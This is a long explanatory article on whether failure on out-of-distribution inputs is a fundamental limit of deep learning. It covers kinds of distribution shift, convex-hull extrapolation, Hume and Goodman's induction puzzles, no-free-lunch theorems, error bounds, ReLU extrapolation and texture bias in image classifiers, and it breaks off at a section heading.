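# Out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks and whether it is a fundamental limit of deep learning

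## What it means for a case to lie outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to give correct answers on cases unlike the examples it learned from. A program that learned to recognise cats from photographs may fail on a cartoon cat, and one that learned to add three-digit numbers may fail on thirty-digit numbers. The problem is more serious for neural networks than for ordinary software because networks learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some researchers regard failures on unfamiliar cases as a fundamental limit of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Others think more data, larger models or new methods can fix them. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because "unlike the examples" has several meanings and a network can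 do well under one but badly under another.

### Learning from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (often replacing negative values with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as one probability for "cat" and another for "dog".

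Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how wrong the output is on examples with known answers. Gradient descent calculates how the loss L would change if each weight w increased slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η controls the step size. This is repeated many thousands of times, each time on a fresh batch of examples. Cases absent from the examples have no direct influence on the weights.

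Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token becomes a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, in proportions that depend on the content of both. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. One of the small models in *Nothing from Something* (2026) has 12 layers and 124 million weights. It was trained for 98,000 steps, each on 480 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 48 billion predictions. The loss ended at 2.99, so the model typically gave the true next token a probability of about 5%, out of tens of thousands of candidates.

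The training distribution describes how likely different cases are to appear in the data a model learns from. The standard assumption in learning theory is that training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution (abbreviated i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). Researchers commonly build this assumption into their tests by randomly splitting one dataset, training on most of it and testing on the rest. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing. They say random splitting has been common practice for decades, and point to a wave of studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits failed on other data.

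The assumption rarely holds outside the laboratory. "This is never true in the real world," the computer scientist Sara Beery told students at MIT in 2024. In one of her examples, the manufacturer of the cameras on Google's Street View cars updates the hardware, which changes the statistics of the pictures. In another, a model trained on the streets of Cambridge in one season has to handle the same streets covered in snow.

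### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. The joint probability of an input x and its right answer y factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often the input occurs and p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer for x.

If only p(x) changes, the inputs differ from those in training, but the rule relating them to labels stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The label frequencies can also change while the inputs associated with each label stay the same. Influenza produces much the same symptoms in July as in January, but a cough is far more likely to mean influenza in January,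 so a diagnostic model trained in summer will underestimate that likelihood in winter. The rule itself, p(y | x), can also change. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a translation system that is right in one town can be wrong in another.

The technical names are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, but authors use them differently. Hupkes and colleagues, for example, use "label shift" for a change in the rule. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, classes the same move from photographs to cartoons as a change in the rule, on the grounds that the mapping from image features to "cat" is no longer the one the network learned. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on whether "the rule" means the one a person uses to recognise a cat or the mapping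 from pixels to labels.

A change in the rule that links inputs to outputs can sometimes be turned into a change in the inputs by adding context. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. If the input is only the sentence, the correct answers contradict each other, and adding the product category removes the contradiction. Prompts do this for language models, since the instruction specifies which task's rule applies.

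The severity of a shift in the inputs depends on support, the set of cases that a distribution can produce. Suppose snowy streets make up 1% of the training images and 50% of the images in use. The standard correction multiplies each training example's share of the loss by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training, so every snowy image counts fifty times. The estimate will be noisy if there are few snowy images, but the training data still contain information about snow. If the training distribution never produces snow, the ratio's denominator is zero and no weighting helps. "Out-of-distribution", or OOD, covers both cases that the training distribution makes very rare and cases it never produces.

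### Four senses of "out of distribution"

People who call a test out-of-distribution may mean any of four things. Suppose a model has learned addition from printed sums of numbers up to five digits long, and multiplication from separate exercises. A sum in smudged handwriting is an unfamiliar input, because only its appearance is new. The expression 3 × (14 + 5) is a new combination of known parts if the model has never seen the two operations together. Adding two twenty-digit numbers is a larger instance of a known problem. Adding 23 + 45 in base eight involves a new rule, which makes the answer 70 rather than 68. The digits look ordinary, and the model may have seen the same sum many times with the answer 68.

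These properties vary independently. The handwritten sum may be only two digits long, and the twenty-digit sum contains only symbols that appeared thousands of times in training. A detector for odd-looking inputs would flag the smudges but not the base-eight problem, the one case where the learned answer is certainly wrong.

Measured performance also varies with how a case differs from the training data. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained a model with seven billion weights on about a thousand mathematics problems per experiment, rewarding correct answers. Training on the two easiest levels of a logic puzzle raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles of the same kind. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on two skills separately improved each of them, but the improvement mostly did not carry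 over to problems that needed both at once. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on a third set of problems, which looked familiar but required a new strategy, though no new mathematical rules. These results come from one small model after brief extra training, so they are poor evidence about what larger or later systems can do, but they show that a single figure for "OOD performance" can average over very different abilities.

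### Inside and outside the convex hull

A popular exact definition is geometric. An input with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and the convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Under this definition, a prediction for an input inside the hull is interpolation and a prediction for an input outside it is extrapolation. People often add that networks are good at interpolation and bad at extrapolation.

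The convex hull definition of extrapolation fails for inputs of realistic size. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, each a colour image 32 pixels square, with 3,072 coordinates. Suppose also that the coordinates vary independently and that a new image comes from the same distribution. On any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the order of size. It falls outside the training range only if it is the largest or the smallest, so it falls inside with probability 999/1001, or 99.8%. The chance that all 3,072 coordinates fall inside is (999/1001)^3072, or about 0.2%. The hull fits inside the box that these ranges form, so the chance of landing in the hull is no greater. The definition would therefore class the new image as extrapolation about 998 times in 1,000, even though it comes from the training distribution. Real pixels are far from independent,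 so the chance of landing in the box would be higher for real images.

The point also holds in low dimensions. If the data lie on a circle, any new point on the circle falls outside the convex hull of the old ones, however many there are. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that with high-dimensional data, generalisation requires extrapolation in this sense even when training and test cases share a distribution.

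Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, turned this into a general argument. They started from a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull as d grows, unless the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples. They then tested real image collections, using both pixels and the features of a trained network, which are the 512 numbers it computes from an image just before choosing a label. When they used ten of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of test images from the large ImageNet collection lay inside the hull of the training images. With twenty numbers it was 26%, and with thirty, 1%. Since such networks classify these images well, they concluded that deployed models extrapolate all the time, and that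 being outside the hull is no sign that a model will fail.

The second conclusion seems right, but it is easy to read too much into the first. The geometry is a property of the data, so it would be the same for any learner. It would hold even for a program that copies the label of the nearest training image, and nobody would say that program goes beyond its examples.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull of the training data should be computed in a compressed version of the network's feature space. A network may have 128 features that depend on only a few underlying variables, just as one number can give a position on a winding road. He trained a second network to compress the 128 features into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy,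 and nearly all test images fell inside the hull in that compressed space.

Balestriero and colleagues showed that popular methods of flattening data into two dimensions make points appear to sit among their neighbours even when every point lies outside the convex hull of the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's better evidence came from images compressed to sixteen numbers. About half the test images then fell outside the hull of the training data, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example as predictors of error. Distance predicted errors well, and hull membership added little reliable information. A point just outside the hull was usually safe if it was close to a training example, while a point inside the hull was risky if it was far from all of them.

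So distance in learned features is the better measure. His networks were small, though, and their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the result concerns ordinary variation more than any real shift. The measure can also fail because the network learns the features itself. If they leave out the detail that determines the right answer, a novel case will be close to familiar ones, as the base-eight sum is. When a case is far from all the familiar ones, the network's response depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well.

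### Why language models are harder to judge

Anyone can compute these distances for a public image collection, but nobody outside the developer can compute them for most leading language models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists 1.8 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 15.6 trillion for its successor, Llama 3. The latter is more than 300 times the 48 billion predictions in the small training run above. Training sets this large may well include material that looks exotic to a person.

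The size of the training text would matter less if outsiders could inspect it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, so outsiders can only guess at contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data.

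A language model also usually has more than one training distribution. It first learns to predict text, then trains on instructions with good responses, and then on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. A coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of text from the first stage and nothing in the second. If the model fails on it, the model may have the necessary knowledge and lack only the habit of following such requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution a language model faces, so a change in how graders judge answers is a shift even when every question stays the same.

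When researchers cannot examine a model's training data, they rely on indirect estimates. *OODBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle both images and text, measures how much its images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models. It finds an overlap of 5% or less for at least nine in ten of those models, and uses this result as a premise when it considers closed models, whose data it cannot examine. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the training data of closed models resemble those of open ones. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that never check whether training and test data really differ, sometimes because the training data are unavailable.

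Psychologists have long asked children for the plural of an invented word, "wug", because a child who answers "wugs" cannot be repeating something heard before. A large language model could be, since linguists have been writing about wugs since 1958. A newly invented word is a better test, but without the training data nobody can be sure that the word is new to the model, or tell how similar it is to words in that data.

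## Why training data alone cannot determine answers on unfamiliar cases

A network that does well on its training examples has found a rule that fits them, but other rules fit them equally well and give different answers elsewhere. David Hume raised the general problem in 1739, when he asked what justifies inferring things people have not observed from things they have, such as believing that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing because every earlier loaf was. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference relies on a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this principle, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because inferring that the principle will keep holding from the fact that it has held so far already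 assumes it. Hume thought people would still make such predictions out of custom, since someone who has always found heat with flame cannot help expecting heat from the next flame.

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the puzzle harder. Even if nature is perfectly regular, someone still has to decide which regularity to extend. Call an object "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which is also consistent with its being grue. The two descriptions disagree only about emeralds from 2030 onwards. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" as needlessly complicated for having a date in its definition, because which words need a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue until that date and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as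 "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards".

### Grue in an image classifier

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel happens always to be red, then receives photos in which that pixel is yellow. The rule "cat" fits the training photos, but so does "cat XOR yellow pixel", where XOR ("exclusive or") means that exactly one of the two conditions holds. The two rules give opposite answers on the new photos.

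| Photo | In training? | Answer under "cat" | Answer under "cat XOR yellow pixel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red pixel | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | No | Dog | Cat |

Both rules label every training photo correctly but disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel. A million more photos from the same source would not help distinguish between the rules, since they would all have red pixels. A test set held out from the same collection would not help either.

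The training photos fit two rules equally well, one that tells cats from dogs and one that does the same but calls a cat a dog if one pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule. Since the photos don't favour either rule, the reason must be the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert first published in the 1990s, are the best-known mathematical version of this idea. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories,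 two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what happened the day before.

Classification works the same way. Suppose three features (temperature, colour and smell), each with two possible values, determine whether a bowl is tasty, so there are eight kinds of bowl. If the training data cover six kinds, all four possible labellings of the other two fit the data. Any method will get half of its answers for those two kinds wrong, averaged over the four labellings.

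The result also applies to procedures for choosing between learning methods. In cross-validation, a researcher hides part of the training data, trains several candidates on the rest and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the candidate that predicts it worst. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the two procedures do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over all possible problems.

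That average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the inputs. Under equal weights, the label of one photo carries no information about the label of another that differs by a single pixel. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

The no free lunch theorem covers every input missing from the training set, whether it is unfamiliar or as ordinary as a new photo from the same camera on the same afternoon. Networks do far better than chance on inputs like that photo, so the problems people give them are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. If the theorem proved that networks fail out of distribution, it would also prove that they fail in distribution, which is false.

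Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world, and concludes that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. In his view, anyone who prefers one method must give a reason to think the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform distribution also needs a justification, which he has not given. They keep a weaker result that does not depend on that distribution: any method whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another method does well. A learner that prefers "cat", for example, fails in a world where "cat XOR yellow pixel" is the true rule. This result shows that no method can be right everywhere, but it does not establish how often any particular method will be wrong in the actual world.

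### A bound on error under distribution shift

Learning theorists have also asked how far a test distribution can move before good results in training stop being informative. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on the error. Call the training distribution the source S and the distribution in use the target T, and let H be the set of rules the learner can choose from. For every rule h in H:

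ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

ε_S(h) is h's error rate on the source, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two distributions differ, based on how often pairs of rules in H disagree with each other. For each pair, the gap is the difference between their disagreement rates on the source and on the target. d is twice the largest gap over all pairs, so d/2 lies between 0 and 1. λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in H achieves. It is large when no rule in H has low error on both distributions, as can happen when the source and target emails are labelled by two people who disagree about which emails are spam.

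To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h's error is at most h*'s error plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

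Estimating the bound's divergence term, d, requires no labels from the target. One trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence. A finite sample adds an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. Estimating λ does require target labels, so people usually assume it is small.

The yellow pixel example shows why the bound is often useless. Suppose H contains both "cat" and "cat XOR yellow pixel". They never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so ½ d = 1. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%, even for a network that has learned "cat" perfectly and will make no mistakes. This happens because d depends on the worst pair of rules in H, even if the learner would never choose either of them. Modern networks can represent a vast number of rules, and some pair will usually disagree wherever the new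 inputs look different. Aaronson and colleagues say that the condition for a useful bound is almost never met in the cases people care about, but a bound above 100% is not evidence that a model will fail.

### When a rule based on few features transfers

Aaronson and colleagues obtain a more useful guarantee by considering only the true rule and the rule actually learned. Suppose each input has n features and both rules use at most k of them. Let A be the set of features that at least one of the two rules uses. If the features in A have the same joint distribution in training and in test, the learned rule will almost certainly have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution, even if every other feature changes completely. The number of training examples required is of order

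(d + k log n) / ε

Here d is the VC dimension, not the divergence as before. It measures how flexible the rules are once the k features are fixed, and is the largest number of points that the rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. For rules that draw a flat boundary through k-dimensional space, it is k + 1. The term k log n accounts for not knowing which features matter, because there are at most n^k ways to choose k features from n, and the logarithm of n^k is k log n. The full formula also has a constant and a logarithmic factor, which depends on ε and on the accepted risk of an unlucky sample.

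Irrelevant features increase k log n only slightly. A colour image 32 pixels square has n = 3,072 input numbers. If the rule uses k = 10 of them, k log n is about 80, and doubling n adds only about 7.

The proof starts with a classic result about in-distribution learning. A rule with an error rate above ε gets all m random examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With N candidate rules, the probability that any such rule fits all m examples is therefore below N · e^(−εm), which is tiny once m is much larger than (log N)/ε. For infinitely many candidates, a similar argument uses the VC dimension in place of log N. So with enough examples, every candidate that fits them all almost certainly has an error rate of at most ε on the training distribution.

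The second step extends this result to the test distribution. Whether the learned rule and the true rule give different answers on an input depends only on the features in A. If those features have the same joint distribution in testing as in training, the two rules give different answers exactly as often as they did in training.

A learner can fail on the test even if the features in the true rule have the same distribution as in training. In the photo example, the true rule uses only whether the animal is a cat, and cats may be just as common in the test as in training. A learner that picked "cat XOR yellow pixel" would still be wrong every time, because the pixel's distribution has changed. A learner restricted to one feature (k = 1) could not have picked that rule, which uses two. The restriction also rules out grue, because the ordinary rule for telling green emeralds from blue sapphires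 uses only the kind of stone, whereas the grue version also uses the date.

Exact agreement on A is a strong requirement, so a second theorem relaxes it. It assumes that any event that depends only on the features in A and has probability at least ε in the test is at least r times as likely in training as in the test. The required number of examples then grows by a factor of roughly 1/r. If some relevant kind of case is five times more common in the test than in training, the learner needs about five times as many examples. If that kind of case never occurs in training, r is zero and there is no guarantee. The theorem can therefore explain why a classifier recognises a familiar animal against a new background. It gives no guarantee for a model trained to add five-digit numbers and tested on twenty-digit ones, because all the extra digits matter.

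Goodman's objection about vocabulary applies here too. If "cat XOR yellow pixel" were one of the input's given features, the wrong rule would be the one that uses a single feature. Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that a learner receives the world already divided into features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. This assumption doesn't fit neural networks well, since their first layer often mixes all the input numbers together. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, where each direction can combine many features, but the number of examples needed then generally grows in proportion to n instead of log n. They don't show for either version that gradient descent will find a rule of the right kind, and they list algorithms for doing so as an open problem.

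In the paper's only experiment, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on US census data from Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. They varied how many of 711 columns of data the model could use. With about 100 columns, it scored 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it scored 87.6% on Californians but only 77.3% on Texans. Someone who had only the Californian scores would have had no reason to avoid the model with about 700 columns. The result fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers could not observe which features the true rule uses, and they compared the two states one column at a time instead of jointly.

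### What one stretch of data can identify

So far the competing rules have agreed exactly on the training data, but in real measurements they may differ by too little to detect through the noise. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, using the function sin(x). Between −π and π, one full cycle, sin(x) is almost identical to the polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!, with a typical gap of 0.0016. Over the next cycle the sine wave repeats, while the polynomial climbs to about 800.

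They prove a limit on how well anyone can tell two such candidates apart. Suppose there are m noisy measurements from the first cycle, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the typical gap between the candidates is g. For any method of choosing between them, there is at least one candidate that it will correctly identify with probability no higher than

Φ(√m · g / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero and approaches 1 for large values. With σ = 0.1 and 100 measurements, the limit is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. To make 95% possible takes about 42,000 measurements. So more data from the same range do eventually settle the matter, provided the candidates differ there at all. If they agree exactly, as the two cat rules do, g is zero and the limit stays at 50% forever.

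Unlike the no-free-lunch problem, this problem remains even if we assume that the world is smooth and regular, because a sine wave and a polynomial are both smooth and simple. A little data from outside the original range does help. Aguilar and colleagues gave a selection procedure four candidate descriptions of the sine data. Cross-validation within the range selected the correct one in 244 of 300 trials, and testing the candidates on a narrow strip just beyond the range selected it in all 300. However, the correct description was among the four candidates, and a researcher with a new problem can't assume that it will be.

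In another of the paper's experiments, a network trained on noiseless values of sin(x) from the first cycle, with x as its input, had an error of 0.3% within that cycle and 156% over the next. An otherwise identical network given sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs had an error of 0.3% over both cycles. The second network's inputs already included the answer, and its success also depended on the true process being periodic. If the polynomial had been the true process, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8%.

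A more informative test was to predict how long real planets take to orbit their stars, given each planet's distance from its star and the star's mass. The training data were 1,881 planets orbiting at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the test data were 481 planets farther out. Kepler's third law becomes a straight line when the quantities are replaced by their logarithms. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 4.2% on the near planets and 3.8% on the far ones. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 4.4% on the near planets but 61% on the far ones. Both methods fitted the near planets about equally well, but only the straight-line method had to extend the same linear relationship to the far planets, where it still holds.

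People face the same problem. An astronomer who had seen only the near planets would also need some reason to extend a straight line, and Hume's account of custom was about human beings. People can draw on much more, including other branches of physics and a lifetime of experience, but these are further data and further assumptions. They must still choose among rules that fit everything seen so far.

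Underdetermination therefore limits every learner, so it cannot by itself be a limit specific to deep learning. Such a limit would have to concern which rules networks favour or which rules training can find. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues report that several kinds of network tend towards rules of low degree when written as polynomials, which would favour "cat" over "cat XOR yellow pixel". Aguilar and colleagues tested what training can find by giving sequence models a task whose answers repeated at a fixed interval. The models continued the pattern almost perfectly when the researchers built that interval into the position encoding. When the models had to learn the interval, training did not reliably find it, even though they could have represented it.

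## How a network's built-in preferences shape its answers on unfamiliar inputs

A network's inductive bias has several sources. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations, makes some functions easier to represent than others. The initial weights and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them) affect which of many possible routes training takes. The data and the loss function matter too, since a network trained to name objects may depend on different features from one trained to predict the next frame of a video. Two networks that differ in any of these ways can agree on every training example and still disagree on inputs far from the training data.

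### Straight lines beyond the data

The effect of architecture is the easiest to calculate. Many networks replace negative values with zero by using rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z). With a single input x and one layer of such units, the whole network computes

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢx + cᵢ)

Each unit is flat on one side of x = −cᵢ/wᵢ and sloped on the other, so the sum is a chain of straight segments that bends wherever a unit switches on or off. There are finitely many units, so there is a last bend, and the function is a straight line beyond it. Deeper ReLU networks also consist of finitely many linear pieces, so their output eventually becomes linear along any straight path away from the data.

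Suppose such a network has learned x² from the examples 0, 1, 2 and 3, and joins them with straight segments. The function

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, x − 1) + 2 · max(0, x − 2)

does this exactly, giving 0, 1, 4 and 9. The slopes of its three segments are 1, 3 and 5. Beyond x = 3 it keeps the last slope, so at x = 10 it predicts 9 + 5 × 7 = 44, where the truth is 100. At x = 100 it predicts 494 instead of 10,000. Filling the gaps between 0 and 3 with more examples hardly helps. The slope at the edge would approach 6, the true slope of x² at 3, and the prediction at x = 10 would rise only to 51.

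A ReLU network could represent a further bend at x = 4, but no training example would lead it to learn one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that training doesn't produce the right bends by chance either. Their theorem covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent in a regime where each weight barely moves. Outside the training region, such a network quickly becomes almost linear along every direction from the origin. Deeper networks did the same in their experiments. ReLU networks of this kind therefore can't extrapolate most non-linear functions, though they can learn a linear one if the training examples cover every direction.

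According to the same paper, a network can do better on unfamiliar inputs if the non-linear part of the task is built into the architecture or the input features, so that the network has only a linear function to learn. In the example above, supplying x² as an input would be enough. A less trivial example is finding the shortest route between towns. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and taking the smallest total. If the architecture already takes the minimum over neighbours, the trained part only has to learn the addition. If it sums over neighbours instead, the trained part has to approximate the minimum, which it does reliably only within the range of its training examples.

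A recent result in materials science fits this advice. *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory* (Wanjek, 2026) describes work by Tasuku Sugiura and Teruyasu Mizoguchi at the University of Tokyo on predicting formation energy, which indicates how readily elements combine into a material. They fitted a fairly simple mathematical model to features from three existing networks trained on millions of atomic structures. They trained this model on alloys that were in a public database in 2018 and tested it on alloys added over the next three years. For alloys whose energies lay outside the training range, its error was 68% lower than that of a widely used neural network that learns features and prediction together. However, the borrowed features also carry information from millions of extra structures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning features and prediction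 separately. Mizoguchi says the method still has trouble with fundamentally different kinds of chemical bonding and with elements that are rare in the training data.

Good features aren't always enough. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the logarithms of planetary data, and it still did badly on the far planets. A network that extrapolates in a straight line also needs the right slope at the edge of its training data, and a good fit to the near planets did not ensure that.

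### Same data, different answers

The starting weights and the optimiser can affect a network's answers on unfamiliar inputs even when the architecture is fixed. Suppose a model scores a picture as shape weight × shape + texture weight × texture, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Every training cat has shape 1 and texture 3, with a target score of 1. Every training elephant has shape −1 and texture −3, with a target score of −1. Texture has the larger values because it is the stronger signal in the pixels. Any pair of weights with shape weight + 3 × texture weight = 1 fits the training data perfectly, so there are infinitely many solutions.

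Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so the texture weight moves three times as far as the shape weight. Starting from zero, training ends at 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for texture, and texture then accounts for nine tenths of every score. Some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale the steps, so in this example both weights would move about equally and end near 0.25. If the shape weight starts at 1 and the texture weight at 0, the model already fits the data and training changes neither.

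| Starting weights (shape, texture) | Steps | Final weights | Score for a cat shape with elephant texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Proportional to input | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.8, "elephant" |
| 0, 0 | Equal | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.5, "elephant" |
| 1, 0 | Either | 1, 0 | 1, "cat" |

All three models make no errors on ordinary cats and elephants. One extra training picture, a cat shape with elephant texture and a target of 1, would remove the ambiguity, because only the weights 1 and 0 fit both this picture and the rest of the training data.

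### Shortcuts in image recognition

Researchers have run nearly the same test on real networks. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes how Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and their colleagues made hundreds of pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the silhouette of a cat filled with cracked grey elephant skin. People almost always answered "cat", while four image classifiers leaned towards "elephant". Texture was a shortcut for these networks, a pattern that predicts the right answer in training but doesn't make it right.

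In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues argue that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, relied on texture because it was enough for the task. Networks restricted to small patches of an image still did well on ImageNet, so training did little to make any network learn how the parts of an object fit together. The team also retrained a standard architecture on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a guide to the label. The retrained network relied mainly on shape. This is strong evidence that the texture preference came largely from the data and could change with them.

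More generally, networks also tend to rely on cues that are easy to read off. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) summarises earlier findings that, when several cues predict the label, models often pick up misleading ones that are linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the features is enough to tell the classes apart. Its own test uses pairs of pictures made from the same patches, arranged to look like a different object in each picture. A classifier that only registers which patches are present can't tell the two pictures apart.

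Recent networks are still weak at recognising objects by shape. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others kept only a texture, such as fur with no outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but not its overall outline. Whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks did worse than the people, and none fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. The errors included mistaking cats for crossword puzzles, according to the Rhein-Zeitung (2026).

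*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* measures a similar gap. Its pictures, made from 3D models, again combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When only the outer contour showed the shape, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials on average and the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials when asked for it and the texture in 56% when asked for that. The tasks differed because the networks had no instruction about which cue to use, but they scored only 61% even when either answer counted as correct. These networks favoured shape slightly over texture, unlike the four classifiers in the earlier experiment, but their larger problem was that they often recognised neither.

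Networks' difficulty with silhouettes doesn't show that they can't learn shape, because a network trained on photographs may have seen few silhouettes, while people have seen shadows, road signs and line drawings all their lives. Different training can also close a related gap between networks and people. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, evaluated networks trained on sequences of images of a scene from several viewpoints and on information about how the observer moved. Unlike earlier models, these networks matched human accuracy in experiments on 3D perception. That task differs from naming a silhouette, but it also requires more than texture.

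The training objective seems to matter for moving images as well. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared networks with human perception and with activity in the part of the macaque brain that represents objects. When objects' appearance changed but their motion did not, people and macaque neurons generalised, while most networks trained to recognise what is in a video did poorly. Networks trained to predict how a scene would develop did much better, perhaps because recognising textures is little help in predicting what comes next. Their internal activity was also the closest to the macaques', though no network reproduced the way the macaque response shifts over time from appearance towards motion.

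### Accuracy on the line

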